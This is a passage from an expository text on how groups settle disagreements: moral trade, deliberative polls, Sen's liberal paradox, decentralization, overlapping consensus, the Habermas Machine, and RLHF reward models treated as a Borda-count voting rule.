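None of these payments would tempt Ben, who thinks it wrong to pave over living soil. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more open to trading it for another sacred value. Ben might reject $10,000 for his consent to a car park but consider Dev's offer to restore a larger piece of land elsewhere. Ord suggests that a currency people could spend only on moral services might make such exchanges feel less like selling a principle.

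A person with an absolute rule can also bargain without breaking it. Victoria may refuse to eat meat at any price, but her deal with Paul doesn't require her to. She buys his cooperation with money, which she is willing to give up. Ben could likewise offer Dev his own parking space in return for leaving the soil alone.

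## Does discussion make agreement or a clear vote more likely?

Bargaining and voting both take what people want as given. In a bargain, Ben can give up a parking space to save the soil without anyone persuading him of anything. Supporters of deliberative democracy think people should exchange reasons before they decide, because hearing one another out may change what they want.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and rational discussion. In what he calls the ideal speech situation, people raise, answer and weigh every argument without coercion. No real meeting comes close to this. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in 1989 that participants should look for reasons everyone can accept, but admitted that they may not find any even in an ideal discussion, in which case the group should vote.

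Discussion could bring members of such a group closer to the same answer, which would leave less to settle by vote. It could also lead them to see the question in the same way, which would make a clear winner more likely even if they still disagreed.

### Agreeing on what the question is about

*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, where people prefer the same option, from meta-agreement, where they see the options as lying along the same line, even if they prefer different points on it. If their rankings also fit that line, their preferences are single-peaked and majority votes cannot cycle.

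In the neighbours' second profile, which produces a majority cycle, Dev and Emil want the car park most, then the garden, then the playground. Suppose that after a long talk all five neighbours see the choice as one about how much of the plot should stay green. The garden is at one end of that scale, the car park is at the other, and the playground, which has some grass, is in between. Dev and Emil still want the car park most, but they now rank the playground above the garden because it is closer to the car park on the scale. The playground then beats both rivals by three votes to two, so there is no longer a cycle, even though all five neighbours have kept their first choice.

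List breaks this process into three steps. The group has to agree on one line, agree where each option lies on it, and form preferences that fit it. Good information can often settle where the options lie, and forming preferences that fit the line mostly takes consistent thinking. Agreeing on the line is much harder, because it means deciding which consideration matters most. People who agree about what a new factory would do to a river and to local wages may still disagree about whether the decision is mainly about the river or the wages.

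The choice of line can also determine the winner. If the neighbours had instead come to think the choice was about how much children would get out of the plot, the playground would be at one end, the car park at the other and the garden in the middle. Carla, who wants the playground most, would move the garden up to second place, and the garden would win. A member who persuades the others what the choice is about may therefore have as much influence as one who controls the agenda.

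List and the political theorist John Dryzek have argued that discussion is more likely to produce agreement about the question than about the answer. Work by William Gehrlein that List cites found only a weak link between how similar people's rankings are and how rarely cycles occur, so moving part of the way towards the same answer protects a group from cycles less than one might expect. But other studies that List cites suggest that majorities will probably rank the options consistently if about three-quarters of voters, or even fewer, fit the same line.

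### Testing the idea with deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same survey again. Moderators don't steer them towards or away from consensus.

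List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine of these polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. The polls asked people to rank three to five options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated

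*S* = (number of people whose rankings fit the line) / (number of people in the sample)

In the neighbours' second profile, the best line puts the garden in the middle, because only Carla ranks it last. This line fits four of the five people, so *S* is 80%. Their votes still cycle, so a high score doesn't rule out cycles, though it makes them less likely. If nobody ranks two options equally, *S* is at least two-thirds when there are three options, one-third when there are four, and about 13% when there are five.

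On average, *S* rose by 10 percentage points over the weekend. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew by the end.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average *S* before | Change, all participants | Change, less informed half | Change, better informed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 points | +13 points | +21 points |
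| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 points | +10 points | +13 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 point | −11 points | +8 points |

The last two columns cover only the ten issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge. In each of those ten, *S* rose more among the better informed half. This suggests that preferences lined up because participants were thinking about the options, not simply because they were copying the rankings of politicians they trusted. On the airport in New Haven, Connecticut, and on the Australian republic, *S* fell among the less informed because the line that fitted most people changed during the weekend and many less informed participants kept rankings that fitted the old line.

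The clearest case was the question of how the towns around New Haven should share property taxes. The options had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. The proportion of people whose rankings fitted that order rose from 52% to 80%. Half the participants discussed taxes first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the rise came while it was discussing taxes, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the rise.

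Discussion did not generally increase agreement on the answer. The chance that two randomly chosen people with a favourite option would favour the same one rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by about 5 percentage points on average. On New Haven's taxes it hardly moved, from 32% to 31%, even though people's rankings of the options came to fit a common pattern more closely.

Two details in the published figures weaken the case for discussion as a remedy for cycles. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so in none of them did talking end a cycle, though it did change which option won on eight. And in three of the Texas polls, about a third of the participants had no single favourite among the electricity policies at the start, compared with fewer than 5% at the end. Someone without a favourite cannot have single-peaked preferences, so some of the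 rise in single-peaked preferences there came from people making up their minds. In New Haven, however, the share that fitted the line rose even among people who had a favourite, from about 57% to 82%.

### When a small change of mind creates a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation on a computer and found that groups tended to move towards single-plateaued preferences. These are like single-peaked preferences, except that a person may have several equal favourites side by side. A neighbour who would be equally happy with three or six parking spaces, but likes zero and nine less, has a plateau instead of a peak. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that this is the pattern that matters for consistent majorities when people can rank options equally, and that meta-agreement does not explain how groups reach it.

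They also found that when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, rational deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. This held whether or not the participants had reached meta-agreement.

A case with three people shows how this is possible.

| Neighbour | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | garden, playground, car park | garden, playground, car park |
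| Ben | playground, car park, garden | playground, car park, garden |
| Carla | car park, playground, garden | car park, garden, playground |

At first the playground beats both rivals by two votes to one. Ana then convinces Carla that a garden would be better than a playground, but Carla still wants the car park most. This one change produces Condorcet's cycle. If Ana had persuaded Carla to rank the garden first, it would have had a clear majority. Discussion that changes people's views only slightly can therefore make a group's vote less decisive.

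The simulations show what can happen under certain assumptions about how people change their minds, while the polls recorded what real participants did. But those participants had volunteered for a weekend of open-minded discussion with strangers. Committee members who have defended the same positions for years may be more like the biased participants in the simulations.

### America in One Room

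Discussion might still bring hostile groups closer together, even if it rarely produces agreement on the answer. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results of America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 voters answered nearly the same questions without attending.

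The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26, the parties began far apart, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together on 22 of the 26. The researchers counted a significant narrowing compared with the control group on 20 of them, including one where both parties ended up on the same side.

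| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1, then 4.7 | 3.3, then 2.4 | 3.8, then 2.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3, then 2.6 | 8.3, then 6.3 | 5.1, then 3.8 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2, then 6.2 | 7.2, then 8.6 | 2.9, then 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of public investment in clean energy | 3.5, then 3.0 | 8.1, then 7.9 | 4.6, then 5.0 |

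On the first three proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank because one moved further. On the fourth, the gap grew slightly. This looks more like persuasion than compromise, since the parties did not meet in the middle on any of these proposals.

Participants also came to like the other party's supporters better. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, though both remained well below 50. The control group's ratings barely changed. Ratings rose most among participants who had taken extreme positions on many of the proposals.

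These findings are compatible with List and colleagues' finding that agreement on the answer did not generally rise. Two parties' averages can converge while the people within each party disagree as much as before. The issues also differed. In Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not divided them so sharply.

The participants may have been unusually willing to listen. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), 2,741 people in the group selected for the event completed the first survey, and the organizers chose 526 of them, fewer than one in five, from those willing to attend. The researchers later found almost no difference between how participants and the control group had initially viewed people who strongly disagreed with them, so the low participation rate is less worrying than it looks.

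Most of the changes in opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later, during a bitter presidential campaign. The participants' views on the 26 polarized proposals had moved much of the way back, and the remaining differences seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group.

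The weekend does seem to have had other lasting effects. A year later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more confident that their political opinions were worth hearing. Joe Biden also led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 percentage points among participants, compared with about 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", mostly among people with moderate views. They found no sign that people dropping out of the study explained the gap, but such a large difference after one weekend should be treated with some caution, particularly because the participants had chosen to attend.

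Fishkin and his co-authors argue that a deliberative poll is not undermined if people later drift back to their old views, because its purpose is to record what they think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence if someone acts on the result straight away. If the neighbours talk on Saturday and vote on Sunday, it may not matter that Dev has gone back to his old view by next summer. It matters more if they need his consent for the playground every year.

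### Does talking push groups to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that when members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to move them further in that direction, a pattern known as group polarization. He argues that this happens because the group hears more arguments for the side it already favours, and because members adjust their views to match those of people whose approval they want.

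Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla meet without Dev and Emil. Each knows a different argument for the garden, and all three know the same argument against it. After an honest exchange, each has heard three arguments for the garden and only one against. All three will probably feel surer about the garden, even if nobody has pressured anyone. If Dev and Emil hold a similar meeting about the car park, the two sides will be further apart when all five next meet.

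Another concern is that confident, well-educated or wealthy members may sway the rest. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for both problems in 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere. Each of the 372 small groups discussed several of the 139 issues, so the researchers could compare a group's opinions before and after discussion in 2,601 cases.

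The researchers found very little sign that discussion drove groups to extremes or towards the views of their more advantaged members. The average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in 45% of cases, when it should have done so in well over half if discussion generally drove groups to extremes. Groups moved towards the initial views of their male members in somewhat fewer than half the cases, and the same was true for better educated and richer members. Members' opinions became more alike in 60% of cases, but the average change in similarity was tiny. The average person moved by about a fifth of the length of the scale, so participants were not simply clinging to their old views.

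These figures measure changes in opinion, so they cannot show whether everyone had an equal chance to speak. Men could have done most of the talking even in groups that did not move towards the men's views. Fishkin co-wrote this study and the studies of America in One Room and the 13 issues, so much of the favourable evidence about deliberative polls comes from people who developed or ran them.

A larger limitation is that participants in a deliberative poll do not have to decide anything together. Luskin and colleagues think this is one reason the groups avoided these problems. The organizers discourage participants from announcing which option they prefer, forbid shows of hands and collect final opinions in confidential questionnaires. They also assign people to groups at random, so each group is likely to hear arguments from several sides. Members of a jury or committee that must reach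 a joint decision face more pressure to conform, and Luskin and colleagues note that other forms of organized discussion have sometimes produced strong effects of this kind.

The neighbours could copy some of these precautions by discussing the advantages and drawbacks of each use of the plot before anyone names a favourite, and then voting by secret ballot. But they can't choose five people at random from a large population, and if all five neighbours love gardens, better rules of discussion won't supply the missing arguments for other uses.

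### People who were not in the room

Discussion among a few hundred people also leaves everyone else's views unchanged. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if participants change their minds, their conclusions may no longer represent the people who stayed at home, who have not heard the arguments and may disagree with the result.

The Australian poll of 1999 shows how far a group's views after discussion can differ from the public's. Before the discussion, 21% of participants with a favourite option wanted a republic with a president appointed by parliament, the proposal in that year's referendum. Afterwards, 64% did, but about 55% of voters rejected the proposal in the referendum. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since participants ranked three options while voters could say only yes or no, and some voters who wanted to elect a president directly may have voted no. Still,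 a government that had relied on the poll to judge what the public would accept would have been badly mistaken.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) sets out three replies. The first is that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, even if it doesn't think so now. That may justify treating the result as advice, but it gives someone who disagrees little reason to feel represented. The second is to publicize the participants' reasons through the media, though this may have little effect on highly polarized issues. The third and most ambitious is to have the whole public deliberate. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day", with face-to-face meetings across the country a few weeks before an election. This would be an enormous undertaking, partly because every small group would need somebody to run it.

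Software might make this cheaper. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups, on a Stanford University platform with no human moderator. The platform gives people 45-second turns, prompts those who have been silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It leaves some choices to the participants, such as whether they have discussed a proposal enough. The participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators.

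Opinions changed much as they had in Dallas. Compared with a control group of 661 people, participants changed their views significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties. On many questions, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear power stations in the energy supply. Most of the movement was again in one direction, and majorities of Republicans still resisted a firm deadline for giving up oil and gas. Software can evidently run this kind of discussion well enough to change minds, but this test involved only a thousand volunteers, not a whole electorate.

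### The Habermas Machine

The Stanford platform manages a conversation between people. A system from Google DeepMind, the Habermas Machine, instead writes a statement that the members of a group might all endorse. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the government should provide free childcare for everyone.
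2. A large language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. It shows the leading drafts to the members, who rank them, and their real rankings determine the winner.
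5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the opinions and critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank these in turn.

The second model is a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score another system's outputs. Tessler and colleagues trained the system over several rounds to maximize group members' ratings of its statements.

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and climate change. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators in 56% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if they had liked both equally. Tessler and colleagues report that participants also found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine could be much cheaper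 than human mediators, because it can write statements for thousands of groups at once.

The groups were also less divided afterwards, because members' opinions often moved towards a shared position. Groups did not become less divided when people read one another's opinions without a mediator, so learning what others think doesn't explain the effect on its own. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

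A system trained to please a group might learn to ignore the minority. In a group with four supporters and one opponent, a statement that delights the four could get a high average rating. Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording of successful statements and found that these statements respected the majority's position but also included the dissenters' views. This is encouraging, though the majority gives up much less by including a dissenter's view in a paragraph than by giving that person part of what they want.

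Other evidence on such systems is still limited. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that there has been much speculation about using language models in deliberation, and many demonstrations, but relatively little testing of how well they work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Users of the Habermas Machine write to a computer and never speak to one another, which fits oddly with Habermas's idea that people should persuade one another. Writing to a computer protects shy members from loud ones, but it also removes the personal contact that may have helped Republicans and Democrats in Dallas to like each other better.

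A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the decision open. All five neighbours could agree that the plot should be "safe, attractive and useful to the whole street" without getting any closer to choosing between a garden and a car park. A system rewarded for approval has some incentive to write vague statements, because they give people less to object to. The critiques may limit this if members complain that a draft avoids the issue.

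The same method could be more useful for writing proposals than statements of principle. In the bargaining games that Ali ran with language models, deals that would have benefited everyone often failed because nobody proposed them. A mediator that could predict how each neighbour would rank the uses of the plot might find that all five prefer a playground to leaving it vacant, and put the playground to a vote while Ana still insists on the garden and Dev on the car park.

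## Which disagreements can be left without a collective decision?

The five neighbours need a collective decision about the plot because they share it, but not about the colour of Ana's front door or the books on Dev's shelves. If a group leaves a matter to each person or to smaller groups, people with different values don't have to persuade or outvote one another. But this can leave everyone worse off than they could have been, and the group still has to decide which matters to handle this way.

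### The liberal paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that even a small amount of personal freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle. Its example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |
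| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it. Prude hates the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

A liberal would let Prude and Lewd each decide what he himself reads. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he would read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he would leave it unread. But both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle the group must prefer that too. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another.

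Sen's theorem generalizes the example. If a rule respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, some combination of individual preferences will make it produce a cycle. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't need the independence condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewd's and Prude's preferences as "meddlesome". One response to the paradox is to assume that people are more tolerant, but this avoids the paradox by excluding the people whose preferences cause it. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's example of moral trade, cares what Paul eats because she thinks animals suffer for it, and she would not accept that her preference is meddlesome.

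Sen's own solution relies on self-restraint. Prude may still wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book, but decide that this wish shouldn't count in deciding whether Lewd reads it. The unanimous preference then no longer determines the outcome, and Lewd reads the book.

### Nozick's and Gibbard's replies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) rejected the idea that rights help to rank outcomes. He wrote that "rights do not determine a social ordering but instead set the constraints". People exercise their rights as they please, and the group chooses only among the options that remain. If Prude leaves the book closed and Lewd reads it, the group has nothing left to decide.

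Both men would still have preferred Prude to read it. Mezzetti's *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights* (1987) points out that Nozick's scheme allows such inefficient results. Nozick can accept them because he judges an outcome by how people arrived at it. They are harder to accept for someone who cares about the outcome itself.

The two men might try to make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that the state would have to enforce the contract. To do so, the state would presumably have to check what two adults read at home, which would invade their privacy.

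Allan Gibbard found that rights can also conflict with one another, even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana and Dev can each paint their own front door red or blue. Ana wants the doors to match, and Dev wants them to differ. If both are red, Dev can use his right to paint his blue. Ana can then paint hers blue to match, Dev can change his back to red, and Ana can do the same, so both doors are red again. For Nozick this is not a contradiction, because each is free to keep repainting. One of Gibbard's remedies protects a person's choice only if the preference behind it doesn't depend on what others do in their own private matters.

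Gibbard's solution to Sen's paradox, published in 1974, makes rights alienable. A person forfeits a right if, after they used it, other people's rights or a unanimous preference would lead to an outcome they like no better than the one they were trying to avoid. Prude has the right to refuse to read the book, but Lewd would then read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore forfeits his right and ends up reading the book.

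*Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) shows that people can exploit this rule by lying. In an example adapted from Gibbard, Angelina wants to marry Edwin, who would rather stay single. A judge is also willing to marry her, but Angelina and Edwin both like that outcome least, so Edwin can safely refuse her. If Angelina claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, however, Edwin forfeits his right to refuse and has to marry her. He could respond by claiming that he would rather she married the judge than him. If neither backs down, she marries the judge, which is the outcome they both like least.

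### Who decides what is private?

The economist Michael Farrell objected to Sen in 1976 that a liberal would say society has no choice to make about what Lewd reads, not that Lewd should have the deciding vote. Yet Farrell admitted that people's disagreement about how much to leave to individuals is itself a major political issue.

Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, use smoking to illustrate the difficulty. Few people object if a smoker and a non-smoker each choose their own shirts. But when they share a public space, society must choose between granting the smoker a right to smoke and granting the non-smoker a right to clean air. The paper also notes that versions of Sen's paradox still arise when theorists define rights, in the spirit of Nozick, as the actions each person may take.

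### Letting each town choose

A group can also leave a decision to smaller groups. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates stated the standard argument for this, known as the decentralization theorem. If towns don't affect one another and a central government has no cost advantage, giving each town the level of a public service that suits it best produces at least as much welfare as any uniform level.

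Suppose two towns of equal size are building parks. The first town values each park within its borders at $600,000, and the second values each at $200,000. In either town, the first park costs $50,000 and each further one costs $100,000 more than the last, because the town uses the cheapest sites first. If each town decides for itself, the first builds six parks and the second builds two, for net benefits of $1.8 million and $200,000. If a central government must build the same number in both, four parks in each town gives the highest total net benefit. The first town then gains $1.6 million and the second gains nothing, so the uniform policy costs the towns $400,000 in total.

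Spillovers weaken the case for local choice. Suppose residents also use the other town's parks, and value each at a fraction *s* of what a park in their own town is worth to them. Each town ignores its neighbour when it decides how many to build, while the central government takes both into account. If *m* is the average of the two towns' values and *δ* is half the difference between them, both in units of $100,000, the gain from local choice in the same units is

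(1 − 2*s*)*δ*² − *s*²*m*²

| Value of a park to each town | No spillover | *s* = ¼ | *s* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and $300,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 | −$400,000 |
| $600,000 and $200,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | −$400,000 |
| $700,000 and $100,000 | $900,000 | $350,000 | −$400,000 |

Without spillovers, the gain from local choice grows with the square of the difference between the towns. A spillover of a quarter is enough to make the uniform policy better for the two most similar towns. With a spillover of a half, the uniform policy is better however much the towns differ.

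This pattern depends on the assumptions. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that greater spillovers can favour local choice if towns would spend more on their own than a central government would, because each town then benefits more from the others' spending. A central government that knew what each town wanted and could set a different policy for each would do at least as well as the towns deciding separately.

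Local choice also works only if people with similar preferences live in the same place, as *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) explains. If park lovers made up half of each town, both towns would have the same argument, and moving the decision from the capital to the town hall would not help. This limit is serious for disputes about values, because Desmet and his co-authors found that most such disagreement lies within countries. It would remain even if every country decided for itself.

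People may also care what happens in towns where they don't live. Someone who thinks every child deserves a good school will be unhappy if the next town chooses a bad one. *Tobin Meets Oates* finds that, for a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system is a national minimum that towns can add to with their own money.

### Do diverse communities share less?

People who remain in one community have to pay for things together, and they may be less willing to if they belong to different groups. In 1999 the economists Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and William Easterly compared the budgets of American cities, metropolitan areas and urban counties. They measured ethnic diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen residents belonged to different groups. More diverse places spent a smaller share of their budgets on schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection, even after the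 researchers controlled for income and other characteristics.

Their explanation was that ethnic groups want different public goods, so each benefits less from a shared budget. Research published in 2007 by James Habyarimana, Macartan Humphreys and colleagues casts doubt on that. Residents of poor neighbourhoods in Kampala, Uganda, played games for money and cooperated more with members of their own ethnic group, but the researchers found no evidence that this was because they shared tastes or cared more about one another's welfare. Members of the same group seemed to expect cooperation from each other, and they could more easily find someone who had let them down.

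The political scientist Jessica Trounstine argued in 2016 that segregation explains low spending in American cities better than diversity does. When groups live in separate neighbourhoods, each can see a new road or park as something for the other side of town. Rachel Gisselquist and colleagues reported the same year that more diverse districts in Zambia actually did better on some public services.

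All these studies measure ethnicity, which is a poor guide to values, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people want different things. They suggest that a group's trouble in providing shared goods may come from mistrust or from where people live. Letting each neighbourhood run its own services could worsen the problems that come from where people live.

### Agreeing without sharing reasons

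People who need a common rule may not need to agree on the reasons for it. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life, even if they are all reasonable. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different world views support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. For example, a believer may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

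Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. Two churches that tolerate each other only because neither can win will stop doing so once one of them grows strong enough. If each has its own moral reasons for toleration, the arrangement should survive a shift in power. But Rawls included only "reasonable" views, meaning those whose supporters are willing to live with others on fair terms, so the consensus does not settle disputes with a group that wants to impose its religion on everyone.

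The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 1995 that people often do better to agree on a particular result without agreeing on the general theory behind it. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For instance, people may all want to protect an endangered species, although one thinks humans have duties to nature and another hopes the species will yield a medicine. Judges often decide cases this way, and the losing side gives up less when a court rules against it without also rejecting its deepest beliefs.

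Leaving the reasons undecided can also keep a group consistent. Suppose a builder owes damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it, and three judges vote on each question.

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's contradict one another. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on damages, where judges 2 and 3 agree on the ruling for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group may sometimes be better off forming no view on a proposition if its members disagree about it deeply enough.

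The next builder whose contract is in doubt can't tell from the ruling how his own case will end. The result also depends on the procedure, since a court that voted on each of the two reasons and drew its conclusion from those votes would have awarded damages.

Some of these agreements are also more fragile than others. The citizens in Mongin's example all wanted a bridge, but only because they disagreed about what it would do to their way of life. One side will turn out to be wrong and will then regret having agreed. Protecting a species need not disappoint anyone in this way, because people who feel a duty to nature and people who hope for a medicine aren't making contradictory predictions.

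### Mouffe's case for open conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Rawls and Habermas are wrong to seek consensus. In her view, every consensus reflects who holds power and excludes somebody, and calling it reasonable or rational hides that. When Rawls labels some views unreasonable, she thinks he is making a political choice that people should be able to contest.

Mouffe calls her alternative agonism. She argues that democratic politics should turn enemies, who want to destroy one another, into adversaries, who fight one another's ideas but accept one another's right to defend them. In her view, voters need a real choice between opposing programmes. She warns that if the main parties all move to the centre, angry voters may turn to movements that define the enemy by nationality or religion.

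Mouffe's agonism is a useful warning about gridlock as well as consensus. A committee that values harmony may leave a hard question off its agenda for years, and whoever likes the status quo wins without having to argue for it. But agonism provides no guidance on what a divided group should do once everyone has made their case. Mouffe's adversaries must also share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they interpret both differently. This requirement looks rather like a thin overlapping consensus, and it also excludes people who don't share that commitment.

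### Decisions that nobody can opt out of

A country can't go to war for only those citizens who support the war. It can excuse conscientious objectors from fighting, but they still live in a country at war and usually pay for it through their taxes. Citizens may support the war for different reasons, but that doesn't spare its opponents from the effects.

Climate policy is like the parks example, but with almost complete spillover. Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so when a country pays to cut its emissions, most of the benefit goes to others. The Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves each country to set its own target. But all countries share one climate, and if they don't decide jointly on total emissions, their separate choices will determine the total.

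A shared constitution is hard to avoid because before a society can leave religion to individuals or parks to towns, somebody must have the authority to assign these matters to them and to rule on cases like smoking, where two claims conflict. People can support the resulting rules for different reasons, and vague wording can postpone some quarrels. But a constitution that leaves religion to each citizen still decides against those who wanted a state church.

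## How does training on human ratings settle disagreements about values?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When annotators disagree, the procedure still has to produce one set of scores, so it acts as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this is and how it can go wrong.

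The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry converts the gap between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z*:

P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula suits people who are all trying to judge the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. But if a vegetarian and a butcher disagree about an answer on eating meat, the formula treats their disagreement as error too.

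The chatbot's own training includes a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If that model gives answer *y* with probability *π*₀(*y*), and *β* is the size of the penalty, the ideal result is a chatbot that gives *y* with probability proportional to

*π*₀(*y*) · *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result.

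### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose someone asks whether eating meat is wrong. Answer A says it is wrong, B explains both sides, and C says it is fine. Of the annotators, 51% rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average (Borda score) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
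| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 1.51 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | 0 |

A beats each rival in a head-to-head vote, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest reward. The average in the fifth column is a form of the Borda count, since it measures how often people rank an answer above a randomly chosen rival.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the rewards always follow this order in an idealized setting, where developers know the true percentages for every pair and can give each answer any score. When the fit is as good as possible, a small change to any one score cannot improve it. This requires that each answer's predicted average win rate equal its real one:

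Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Here *z* ranges over all the answers, and comparing *y* with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Fitted scores can get the averages right and still predict individual comparisons badly. These scores imply that 67% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 49% would. No set of scores could match all three results, because a score for B that reflects that every annotator preferred B to C must also put B well ahead of A.

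B's victory also depends on C being included, even though nobody ranks C first. If annotators saw only A and B, A would win by 51% to 49%. Whoever selects the answers for comparison therefore has some of an agenda setter's power, although in practice another language model often selects them.

### Majority labels change the winner

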